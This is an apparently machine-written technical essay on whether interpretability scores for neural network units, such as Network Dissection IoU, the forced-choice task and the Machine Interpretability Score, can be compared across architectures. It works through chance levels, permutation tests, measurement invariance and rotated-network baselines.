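# Comparing channel interpretability scores across architectures, layers and activation functions

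## What is a channel interpretability score, and when are two scores comparable?

A channel interpretability score measures how well people, or a program standing in for them, can tell what one unit of a neural network responds to. A unit that fires only on dog snouts should score high, while one that fires on snouts, car grilles and a certain shade of green should score low. Researchers compute these scores mostly for networks that process images. They average the scores over a layer or a whole network to rank architectures or to compare early layers with late ones.

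Researchers dispute whether the averages can be used to rank networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) calls its score "comparable across networks", and the longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), puts the phrase in italics. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) examines a different score, people's accuracy in a picture-matching test. It concludes that raw accuracies are "incomparable across architectures", because people with almost no information about a unit still do better than chance, and by more in some networks than in others. The two claims concern different scores, so both could be true. But the objection also applies beyond picture matching. If a score's baseline differs between networks, the score can misrank them even when every network is measured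 the same way.

### Units, channels and layers

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes on the results, called activations. In a convolutional network (CNN), a layer slides a set of small filters across the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurred at each place. A vision transformer, the design behind most recent vision models, instead cuts the image into patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch through its layers.

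Each interpretability score describes a unit, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines as any function that turns the network's input into a single number. A unit can be a neuron, a channel, a weighted combination of neurons (a direction), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active directions from a large dictionary. A channel produces a grid of values for each image, so many scorers take the mean over the grid to get one number. A layer's width is the number of units it contains.

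The activation function and normalisation also shape the activations. An activation function acts on each number separately after the weighted sum. The most familiar one, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero, so many units output zero on many images. Normalisation rescales the numbers to keep training stable. Batch normalisation uses the mean and spread of a channel over a batch of images, while layer normalisation uses the mean and spread across the units for a single input. Engineers pick these components to make training work, but they also change how often and how strongly a unit fires, which is the information every score below starts from.

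### Concept overlap

Network Dissection treats each unit as a detector that outlines one kind of thing in an image, and measures how accurately it does so. It compares the outlines with the labels in Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts covering objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

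The procedure runs as follows. The scorer passes every Broden image through the network and records the activation map $A_k(x)$ of unit $k$ on image $x$. From all positions in all images it finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds only half a percent of the time:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

The map is much coarser than the image, so the scorer enlarges it to the size of the label masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. Pixels at or above $T_k$ form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$. The scorer then compares this mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$ by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area that either covers:

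$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as $c$. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if their IoU exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, the unit is assigned the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches, so ten units that all match "dog" add one to the score.

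The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, the concept occupies 300, and they share 40. The IoU is 40 / (100 + 300 − 40), or 0.11 (own calculation), which is well above the threshold even though 60 of the unit's 100 pixels lie outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank.

Bau and colleagues base their case for comparability on using the same measurement for every network. Each network sees the same images and concepts, and the same rule sets each unit's threshold, so a unit doesn't score higher just because its activations are larger. This is a substantial advantage, but it doesn't show that two equally understandable units will get the same score. Bau and colleagues note that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. If one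 network has more such units than another, the gap between their scores reflects which concepts Broden includes. The stability of the ordering doesn't solve this problem, because those concepts are missing at every threshold. Colin and colleagues object more fundamentally that the method equates being interpretable with matching a labelled concept, when a unit can do one without the other.

### The forced-choice task and its automated form

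Picture matching, a test Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no dictionary. In the version now in use, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images, the queries, activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct picks, averaged over participants, and random guessing gives 50%. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides the largest human data set, with more than 130,000 responses on units from nine models.

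A participant can answer correctly by spotting what the strongly activating images have in common and finding it in a query image. They can also spot what the weakly activating images have in common, find that in a query image, and choose the other one. Colin and colleagues give an example where the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, but the strongly activating images leave its actual preference hard to put into words. A participant can score well on such a unit without understanding it at all.

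In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, handed the same task to a program and named the result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). The program relies on DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images look and whose developers tuned it on human similarity judgements. Write $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ for the query that activates the unit more and $q^-$ for the other. Let $s(q,E)$ be the mean similarity between a query and a set of examples. For each query the program works out how much closer it lies to the positive set than to the negative set:

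$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-).$$

The correct query should have the larger value. A sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, and the MIS is the mean over $N = 20$ such tasks:

$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,(\Delta_{+,i} - \Delta_{-,i})\bigr).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how steeply confidence rises. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it on 5% of the units with human scores, so that the program's scores fall in the human range, and they print $\alpha = 0.16$. That value cannot be right as a multiplier. DreamSim similarities are cosines between −1 and 1, so $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ can never exceed 4 and the MIS could never exceed $\sigma(0.64)$, about 0.65 (own calculation), yet the paper reports model averages between roughly 0.80 and 0.91. Presumably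 0.16 is a divisor, in which case an MIS of 0.9 would require a difference of about 0.35 in similarity, which is believable. Anyone who reimplements the score from the printed formula should check this before comparing results with the published ones.

The score also depends on the choice of images. For each unit, the program takes the 200 most and the 200 least activating of the roughly 1.28 million images in the ImageNet training set. At each end, the 180 most extreme images supply the examples, nine per task, and the other 20 serve as queries. The standard MIS therefore tests a unit on less than 0.02% of the training set at each end of its activation range (own calculation). Two units with the same MIS may behave quite differently on the images in between.

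The program is a good substitute for human participants. Average MIS and average human score correlate at 0.98 across the models in the human data set. Across single units the correlation is 0.80, and noise in the human answers would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues used the program to score more than 70 million units from 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants.

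None of this answers the comparability objection, because the human accuracy that the MIS imitates is the very quantity in doubt. The formula even shows where the trouble comes in. Rearranging its terms (own derivation) gives

$$\Delta_+ - \Delta_- = \bigl(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\bigr) + \bigl(s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\bigr).$$

The left-hand bracket measures how much better the correct image fits the positive examples than the wrong image does. The right-hand bracket measures how much better the wrong image fits the negative examples, which is the process of elimination from the corn example. The two brackets have equal weight. If the positive examples were uninformative, the left-hand bracket would average zero and the right-hand bracket would not change.

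### Explanation tests and label-free scores

Another family of scores evaluates a written description of each unit. This is the standard approach for language models, where the inputs are words and there are no pictures to match. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a language model reads passages on which a unit fires and writes a description. The description is then graded with a prediction task, and the grades are averaged over units to score the whole dictionary or layer.

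In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation, which set the pattern for later scoring methods. A second model, the judge, sees only the description and a new text, and predicts the unit's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), for example, the judge receives the description and a document with numbered tokens, and rates each token on ten levels, from no connection with the description to the strongest possible instance of it. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A cheaper variant, detection, asks the judge only whether the unit fires in a passage. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, switching to detection and open models cut the cost about 150-fold.

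In explanation tests, unlike in picture matching, the score depends not only on the unit but also on the model that wrote the description and the model that made the predictions. A low score may come from any of the three, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a unit is muddled or was just badly described. This affects comparisons between networks whenever the describing model is better with one network's typical units than with another's.

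Some scores use only the inputs that activate a unit most, which a separate model first converts into vectors that represent their meaning. These scores need no labels or predictions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) defines four of them. Clarity measures how easily one can see a common theme in a unit's inputs, polysemanticity measures whether those inputs have several distinct meanings, similarity measures how alike the concepts of two units are, and redundancy measures how much duplication there is within a set of units.

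### Measurement invariance

Raw numbers from these different families should not be compared. An IoU of 0.27, for example, marks a unit as a strong detector, at almost seven times the threshold. As a share of correct answers in the forced-choice task, 0.27 would be far worse than guessing. Colin and colleagues also use a score they call plausibility, which is the similarity between a person's description of a feature and the images that activate it, as computed by the image-and-text model CLIP. That score runs only from 0.13 to 0.35, with a chance level of 0.19, so 0.27 is a good result. The harder problem is deciding whether scores from the *same* procedure mean the same thing for two different networks.

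Psychologists have long worked on this problem because they use questionnaires to compare groups. Members of one group may agree more readily with an item than equally depressed or equally tolerant members of another. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait get the same expected score regardless of their group. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of survey data, sets out three increasingly strict conditions. Both groups must answer the same items. The factor loadings, which are the slopes linking the trait to the answers, must be equal, so that one step up in the trait means the same in both groups. The intercepts must also be equal, so that the scales start at the same point. A difference between group averages can be read as a difference in the trait only if all three conditions hold. *Measurement invariance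 of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire across socioeconomic status* makes the same point about children's mental health. If the intercepts differ, a gap between groups may come from how people understand and complete the form.

Work on AI testing has already adopted this idea. *Position* (2025), which criticises the use of human tests on language models, says that valid comparison between populations requires invariance. When invariance fails, according to the paper, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model and refusal policy in another.

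For units the translation is direct. Let $u$ be how understandable a unit really is and $S$ its score. Networks $A$ and $B$ have comparable scores if, for every value of $u$,

$$E[S \mid u, A] = E[S \mid u, B].$$

Two equally understandable units should get the same expected score, whichever network they come from.

A simple model shows what this demands (own derivation). Let $u$ run from 0, where the examples or description tell the judge nothing about the unit, to 1, where they tell the judge everything. Suppose the expected score in network $m$ rises in a straight line from a chance level $c_m$ to a ceiling $k_m$:

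$$E[S \mid u, m] = c_m + (k_m - c_m)\,u.$$

Setting $u = 0$ shows that comparability requires $c_A = c_B$, and setting $u = 1$ shows that it also requires $k_A = k_B$. The chance level corresponds to the questionnaire's intercept, and the distance from chance to ceiling corresponds to its loading.

A small mismatch in chance level can reverse the ranking of two networks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both networks have a ceiling of 1, but the chance level is 0.50 in $A$ and 0.58 in $B$. If the average unit has $u = 0.5$ in both, the networks are equally understandable, yet $A$ scores 0.75 and $B$ scores 0.79. If $A$ is slightly better, at $u = 0.55$, it scores 0.775, which is still below $B$.

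An experimenter who knows both the chance score and the ceiling can compute the chance-corrected score, (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance), which in this model equals $u$ exactly. Subtracting chance alone removes a difference in floors but leaves any difference in ceilings. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines explanation utility this way, as the accuracy of people's predictions with an explanation minus their accuracy without one. Ceilings can easily differ between networks. For example, a network with coarse activation maps cannot trace a thin outline however faithfully a unit follows its concept, so its best attainable IoU is lower. If the true relation is a curve whose shape varies between networks, correcting for both chance and ceiling still gives wrong values between those endpoints.

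### Activations and the choice of units

The model treats units in both networks as the same kind of thing, which in practice they often are not. Part of the difference comes from where and how the scorer measures the activation. After a ReLU, thousands of images may tie at exactly zero, so the choice of the nine "least activating" images is arbitrary, whereas before the ReLU the same unit has a definite bottom nine. In convolutional layers, Zimmermann and colleagues average each channel over the image, and in vision transformers they use only the linear layers inside the attention heads, which move information between patches. These choices are sensible, but any difference in their data between the two kinds of network is partly due to what they counted as a unit in each.

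A model's average score also depends on which units are included. Zimmermann and colleagues leave out units whose activation hardly varies over the whole training set, since these have no behaviour to understand. This removes nothing in 256 of the 835 models, but in 22 it removes more than 5% of the units, so the averages for those 22 describe only the units that remain.

Colin and colleagues go further and try to match units by their role. They fix a set of 559 images and, for each model, pick the three sparse-autoencoder features that matter most to the model's classification of each image, after excluding features that are active on more than 10% of patches. The features being scored therefore do comparable jobs in each model. The match is loose because one feature can be important for many images, so the procedure yields 1,305 different features in one model and only 545 in another. The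 resulting score also describes only the features a model relies on for these images, and a model could score well even if most of its other features are hard to interpret.

### Real differences and differences that the procedure makes

The definition of comparability depends on $u$, which nobody can observe directly. However, experimenters can construct cases where they know $u$. The easiest is $u = 0$, where they give the judge material with nothing in it to understand and record the score.

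*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows the value of scoring random matrices as a baseline. It compares two "lenses", methods that translate a vector inside a language model into a list of words. A program then rates whether the words form a coherent category. The newer lens raised the ratings of directions taken from the model's weights, but it also raised the ratings of randomly generated matrices, which contain no meaning to find. Part of the apparent gain in interpretability therefore came from the lens. Without the random matrices, the whole gain would have been attributed to better insight into the model. Similarly, if the lens stays fixed but two networks get different scores on material that carries no information, some of the gap between their ordinary scores comes from the scoring procedure.

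A real difference should remain after that correction and also appear in a test with a different design. Colin and colleagues had people click where in a new image a feature would fire and, in a separate experiment, describe in words what the feature represents. Across six models, the click scores and the plausibility of the descriptions correlate at 0.84, which is some evidence that differences hold across designs. But six models is a small sample, and both experiments showed participants the same explanations of each feature (a synthetic image, nine natural images and heatmaps), so a flaw in those materials could push both scores in the same direction.

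## What score does a unit get by chance?

The chance level of a score is the average score of a unit whose label or explanation carries no information about it. For most scores, a line or two of algebra gives this level, assuming that nobody chose the label by looking at the unit's scores. Usually someone has, which can raise the chance level considerably.

### Chance formulas

Suppose a unit's mask covers a share $a$ of all pixels, a concept's mask covers a share $c$, and the two are independent. A random pixel then lies in both masks with probability $ac$ and in at least one of them with probability $a + c - ac$, so the IoU is about

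$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{ac}{a + c - ac}.$$

With $a = c = 0.005$ this comes to 0.0025. The value cannot exceed the smaller of $a$ and $c$ (own derivation). Network Dissection sets $a$ to 0.005 over the whole dataset, so an unrelated concept should usually score below 0.005, one eighth of the 0.04 threshold for counting a unit as a detector. Chance scores can be closer to the threshold in some categories, because the sums include only images with labels from the same category. Zhou and colleagues list 47 textures in Broden, and each texture label fills its whole image, so a typical texture covers about 2% of the texture images. A unit that fires on 4% of the pixels in those images would score 0.014 with a texture it has no preference for (own calculation).

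In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) measured the chance level directly by pairing the output units of two networks with randomly chosen wrong labels. The correct label for each output unit is known because the training task fixes it. The IoU averaged 0.0077 for an object detector tested on the COCO image collection and 0.0007 for a segmentation network tested on ADE20k, one of the collections that make up Broden. The formula gives these values if both masks cover about 1.5% of the pixels for the detector and 0.14% for the segmentation network (own calculation). The size of the labelled objects alone can therefore change the chance level elevenfold.

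The table gives chance levels for other scores, for a unit active on a share $a$ of the inputs and an unrelated concept present on a share $c$ (own derivations). The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. Average precision ranks the inputs by how well they fit the description and averages the share of active inputs among the top-ranked ones. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of active inputs that contain the concept and the share of inputs with the concept that are active.

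| Score | Chance level | $a = c = 0.005$ | $a = c = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | $ac/(a+c-ac)$ | 0.0025 | 0.11 |
| F1 | $2ac/(a+c)$ | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy over all inputs | $ac+(1-a)(1-c)$ | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Cosine similarity of yes/no vectors | $\sqrt{ac}$ | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Average precision | $a$ | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-way forced choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

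Accuracy over all inputs is the most misleading of these. For a rare unit, a completely wrong description scores 0.99, because it correctly predicts that the unit is inactive on nearly every input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 scoring methods and attributes this failure to the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. Cosine similarity does well in the same tests, but according to the paper it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, as expected from the $\sqrt{ac}$ in the table. For average precision, chance is $c$ instead of $a$ if inputs are ranked by activation and the concept provides the correct labels.

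The 0.5 for AUROC also assumes that a tie counts as half a success. The formula that Bykov and colleagues print counts only strict wins. If a unit outputs exactly zero on a share $z$ of images, two randomly chosen images tie with probability $z^2$, so the unit's chance level under the printed formula is $(1-z^2)/2$, or about 0.10 at $z = 0.9$ (own derivation). Standard software gives ties half credit, and the random labels in their experiment did average 0.500 for both networks, but anyone who codes the formula as printed will penalise units that follow a ReLU.

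### Picking the best of many labels

Network Dissection compares each unit with about 1,197 concepts and keeps the best match. Suppose a meaningless unit passes the threshold for any single concept with probability 0.0001, independently of the others. The probability that it passes for at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1197} \approx 0.113,$$

so about 11% of meaningless units would get a label. At 0.001 per concept the figure would be 70%, and at 0.00001 it would be 1.2% (own calculation). The per-concept rate is illustrative, and the result clearly depends on it. Independence matters less. Concepts in Broden overlap, since one pixel can carry the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" together, and overlap usually means fewer separate chances to get lucky. Whatever the overlap, the probability cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, here 12%.

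The per-concept rate can differ between two networks even when their average chance IoU is the same. In a network with a 7 × 7 activation map, half a percent of the positions averages a quarter of a position per image, so a unit's mask consists of a few large patches in at most a quarter of the images. With a 14 × 14 map, the same total area is divided into about four times as many patches, each a quarter of the size (own calculation). Fewer, larger patches make the overlap with any one concept more variable, which produces more high scores by chance. The number of chance detectors in a layer also grows with the layer's width (discussed in a later section).

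Choosing the best of many labels inflates continuous scores too. If $m$ images show a concept and very many do not, a meaningless unit's AUROC is the average of $m$ random ranks, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{12m}$. Broden includes concepts with as few as 10 samples. The best of 1,197 unrelated concepts with 10 images each would reach about 0.79 on average, and the best of 1,000 classes with 50 images each, as in the ImageNet validation set, about 0.63 (own calculation). These are the chance levels for an AUROC maximised over labels, well above the 0.5 expected for a single label chosen in advance.

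This matters for INVERT, Bykov and colleagues' labelling method, which picks the concept with the highest AUROC. In four layers of two networks trained on scene recognition, the best single concept reached 0.88 to 0.90 on average. When the search could join two concepts with "and", "or" and "not", the average rose to between 0.995 and 0.998, but the IoU of the same labels stayed below 0.005. A combination of two concepts can apply to only a few images. If a concept is present in just one image, a meaningless unit's AUROC is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of a thousand such concepts would average 0.999 (own calculation). Bykov and colleagues recognise the problem and offer a setting that excludes concepts below a chosen size. In their tests on ImageNet networks, the unrestricted search typically chose a single class with few images, and requiring broader concepts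 lowered the score.

Choosing labels by IoU can make units look more interpretable than they probably are. In an earlier layer of one of the scene networks, the labels with the best IoU averaged 0.012, about five times the chance level of 0.0025 for a single concept, but their average AUROC was only 0.55. Some disagreement is natural, since IoU uses the unit's activation map and AUROC uses the map's mean over the image.

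### Shuffled labels and held-out images

A permutation test finds the chance level by experiment. The experimenter shuffles the link between activations and labels, so that each image's activation map meets the label masks of some other image, and computes the score again. Many repetitions give the distribution of scores under pure luck. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $T^{(1)}, \ldots, T^{(K)}$ are the shuffled ones, the p-value is

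$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T^{(r)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{K + 1}.$$

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this formula to test whether two models represent the same inputs similarly, and it applies unchanged to units. The added ones prevent a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify.

For Network Dissection, each shuffle should move whole masks between images, which keeps their patches intact and in the same positions. A unit that fires along the top edge of every image will overlap with "sky" even when the sky mask comes from another image. The shuffled scores include that overlap, but the independence formula misses it. Each shuffle should also repeat the label selection by computing all 1,197 IoUs and keeping the highest. The average of these maxima is the right chance level for a best-label score.

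Without the second step, the experimenter must correct for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so a 5% error rate over 1,197 concepts requires $p$ below about 0.00004 for each. The formula above needs at least 23,939 shuffles to produce a value that small (own calculation). The same difficulty arises in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), which tests many layers at once and notes that the number of permutations must rise in step with the number of layers.

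The same paper studies concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted to separate the activations of images with a concept from those without it. The original method used a t-test to assess them. On the concepts examined, the t-test had a false positive rate of 100%, while a permutation test with Bonferroni correction had a rate of 0%. Vectors fitted to shuffled labels do not follow a normal distribution, and the t-test underestimated how much they vary.

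INVERT gives every label a p-value from a test of whether images with the concept activate the unit differently from the rest. In one example, Bykov and colleagues reject a poor label with $p = 0.35$ and accept the labels their search found, all with $p < 0.005$. The test is valid for a concept chosen in advance, but these labels came from a search over 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories. If those 1,473 tries were independent, a meaningless unit would have a 99.9% chance of at least one p-value below 0.005 (own calculation). The real p-values may be small enough for the labels to survive correction for the number of tries, but the stated bound is not enough to show this.

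*Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) likens the search for concept directions to a geneticist's screen for disease genes, and corrects for selection by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are flukes. The usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ with $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$, and accepts the first $k$. With a target rate of $q = 0.05$, about one accepted unit in twenty may be a fluke, which is tolerable if the goal is only to count detectors.

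*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looks for neurons devoted to one concept in models of tabular data. Its null hypothesis is that no neuron is preferentially associated with any concept, so it compares a neuron with the other neurons and a concept with the other concepts, then applies a Bonferroni correction to the two p-values. This test finds neurons that stand out in their layer, but it would be a poor basis for comparing layers, because a neuron that detects dogs stands out less if fifty other neurons in its layer also detect dogs.

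Using held-out data is simpler. The experimenter picks the label on one half of the images and scores it on the other half. If the match in the first half was luck, the expected score in the second is the chance level for a single label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends keeping the two sets of data apart for this reason. Splitting the data leaves few images for rare concepts, since one with ten images has only five left for the final score. It also doesn't remove regularities that both halves share, such as sky at the top of the picture.

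None of these remedies can show that a label is the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis, without correction for multiple tests, found "brain activity" in a dead salmon. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than that study did, because several explanations often fit a record of a network's computations equally well. For example, the best concepts for one unit in the work on INVERT are "nursery", "cradle" and "attic" by IoU, while by AUROC they include "throne room", an indoor apse and "fur". Both sets could pass a permutation test, but the unit's most activating images resemble only the second.

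### The forced-choice task with uninformative examples

In picture matching, nobody chooses a label and there are only two possible answers, so 50% seems a safe chance level. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* uses 50% as its baseline. Colin and colleagues tested that baseline on two of the study's nine networks, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

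They also ran a version of the task that kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images that rank 25,000th of 50,000 in the unit's activations. Images from the middle of the ranking reveal little or nothing about what drives a unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50% if the task measured only how well people understand what a unit responds to.

Accuracy stayed above 50% for both networks. On ResNet-50, 62 participants answered 60.0% of 2,480 trials correctly (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). On ViT-B/32, 46 participants answered 53.6% of 1,840 trials correctly (51.3% to 55.9%). Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination, as in their corn example. If participants solved some trials by elimination and guessed on the rest, they solved about one trial in five by elimination on ResNet-50 and one in fourteen on ViT-B/32 (own calculation).

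The difference between the two baselines is about 4.2 standard errors if every trial is independent (own calculation). Trials by the same person or on the same unit are not fully independent, so the true figure is lower. With 40 trials per person, a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers would reduce it to about 2.4. The baselines probably differ, but the evidence is weaker than the trial counts suggest.

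Elimination is the natural explanation, but the control does not rule out others. Participants in the original study received feedback after every trial, which might teach them that the correct image tends to be, for example, a close-up. A version with uninformative images on both sides would separate such habits from elimination. If accuracy then fell to 50% for both networks, the weakly activating examples would account for all of the above-chance accuracy.

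### Subtraction and headroom

The earlier study had put ResNet-50 ahead of ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline and conclude that the ranking reverses, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. (The rounded percentages give 26.4 for ViT-B/32.)

Subtraction, however, favours the network with the lower baseline. ResNet-50 starts at 60.0% and can gain at most 40 points, while ViT-B/32 starts at 53.6% and can gain 46.4. Under the straight-line model with a ceiling of 1, subtraction leaves $(1-c)u$ instead of $u$. If both networks had a $u$ of 0.57, they would gain 22.8 and 26.4 points, almost exactly what Colin and colleagues found (own calculation).

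The chance-corrected score, which divides by the remaining headroom, removes this bias:

$$\frac{0.83 - 0.600}{1 - 0.600} = 0.575, \qquad \frac{0.80 - 0.536}{1 - 0.536} = 0.569.$$

In this task, $u$ can be read as the share of trials on which participants understand the unit well enough to answer, provided they do as well as people in the control on the other trials.

The result is a tie, with a difference of 0.006 and a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.06 (own calculation). The interval combines the sampling error of the baselines with that of the scores in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which had 63 participants per network answer 40 trials each, or 2,520 trials per network. ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points on the subtracted scores, but the margin of error is 3.7, so the claimed reversal is not statistically secure even on those scores.

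These margins are too narrow because they ignore the variation from sampling units. The study sampled 84 units per network, and in its pilot, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. Unit sampling alone therefore gives the gap between two networks a margin of about 4.5 points (own calculation), which is larger than the 3-point raw gap that the correction was meant to overturn. The study chose its sample sizes to detect gaps of 10 points and reports that most differences between its networks are not significant.

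The headroom formula also relies on assumptions that the experiment does not check. It assumes that participants could reach perfect accuracy on both networks, that baselines from one experiment apply to raw scores from another with different participants, and that how well people understand a unit is unrelated to how easily they can solve it by elimination. If the units that people understand best are also the easiest to solve by elimination, the formula underestimates average understanding by the covariance of the two divided by $1-c$. A covariance of only 0.01 in ResNet-50 would lower its result by 0.025, four times the gap between the networks (own derivation). Measuring a baseline for each unit would avoid this error but would require many more trials.

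### Elimination as understanding

One could object that the baseline should not be removed, because someone who knows what turns a unit off knows something real about it. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a good explanation should describe "which inputs cause a high unit activation, and which do not". The objection is stronger for a unit that takes strongly negative values, because later layers may use those values as much as the positive ones. If a unit's lowest activations all come from corn, "strongly negative for corn" correctly describes part of its behaviour.

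That account helps predict some images but not others. In the standard forced-choice task, the wrong answer comes from the bottom of the ranking, so knowing about corn is often enough to choose correctly. Most images contain no corn and are nowhere near the bottom, and knowing about corn doesn't help predict those. Results with less extreme queries suggest that what people learn from the examples is generally narrow. When the earlier study took queries from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, with matching changes at the bottom, accuracy fell sharply for both networks tested this way. That experiment does not separate elimination from positive recognition, so it cannot show which fails first.

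The objection also changes which chance level applies. If elimination counts as understanding, the baseline returns to 50% for both networks, and the headroom formula gives 0.66 for ResNet-50 and 0.60 for ViT-B/32. If only knowledge of what excites the unit counts, the results are 0.575 and 0.569. An experimenter who has run the control on every network in the comparison can report both. Neither choice puts ViT-B/32 ahead, and ResNet-50's lead under the first reflects the same 3-point gap, which a different sample of 84 units could erase.

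## What do untrained and rotated networks score?

The chance formulas describe a unit whose activations are unrelated to the input. Units in an untrained network have random weights, but each still computes a fixed function of the image, and people can easily recognise some of those functions.

A first-layer channel shows how this happens. Let $x_c(p)$ be the amount of colour $c$ at position $p$, and let $w_c(d)$ be the filter's weight for that colour at offset $d$. Before the activation function, and ignoring the edges of the image, the channel's mean over its $P$ positions is

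$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_p \sum_c \sum_d w_c(d)\,x_c(p+d) = \sum_c \Bigl(\sum_d w_c(d)\Bigr)\,\bar{x}_c,$$

where $\bar{x}_c$ is the image's average amount of colour $c$ (own derivation). Whatever pattern the filter contains, its mean depends only on the image's average colour. A random filter whose weights happen to favour red over blue will rank sunsets at the top and swimming pools at the bottom. Someone who sees nine of each will do well in the forced-choice task, although the network has learned nothing.

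### What each reference holds fixed

A reference network is an altered version of the network under study that the experimenter scores in the same way as the original. Each kind of alteration removes something different.

| Reference | What stays the same | What the experimenter removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activations | Each unit's activation distribution | The link between activations and inputs |
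| Random weights | Architecture and inputs | Everything the network learned |
| Rotated basis | The information in the layer | The original units |

Only shuffling preserves how often each unit fires. Random weights and rotations can both change this rate, and several chance levels depend on it, so each reference network needs its own chance level.

### Rotating AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues used a rotation to decide between two possible explanations of why single units match concepts. One is that almost any direction in a layer's activation space matches some concept, so the units are no more meaningful than other directions. The other is that training aligns particular axes with concepts.

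They took conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, after training on the scene collection Places205. They drew a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ and replaced the layer's 256 outputs $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, and its transpose undoes it. If $g$ stands for the upper layers, then

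$$g(Q^{\top}Qf(x)) = g(f(x)),$$

and a network that works on the rotated units can give exactly the same answers as the original.

Rotating the layer reduced its number of unique detectors by 80%. With partial rotations $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ is no rotation and $\alpha = 1$ is the full rotation, the count fell gradually as $\alpha$ increased. It also fell in ten further full rotations of each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The Places365 network lost more detectors, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its higher starting count.

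They also checked that a network can learn from rotated units in practice. Starting from a Places365 AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy, they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

These results are good evidence that the detector count depends on the axes and cannot be determined from the information in the layer alone. The 20% of detectors that remain after rotation are not a chance level, because the rotated layer still contains everything the network learned, and some mixtures of channels will follow a concept fairly well. Because the count depends on the axes, two networks with equal information and equal accuracy can have very different counts.

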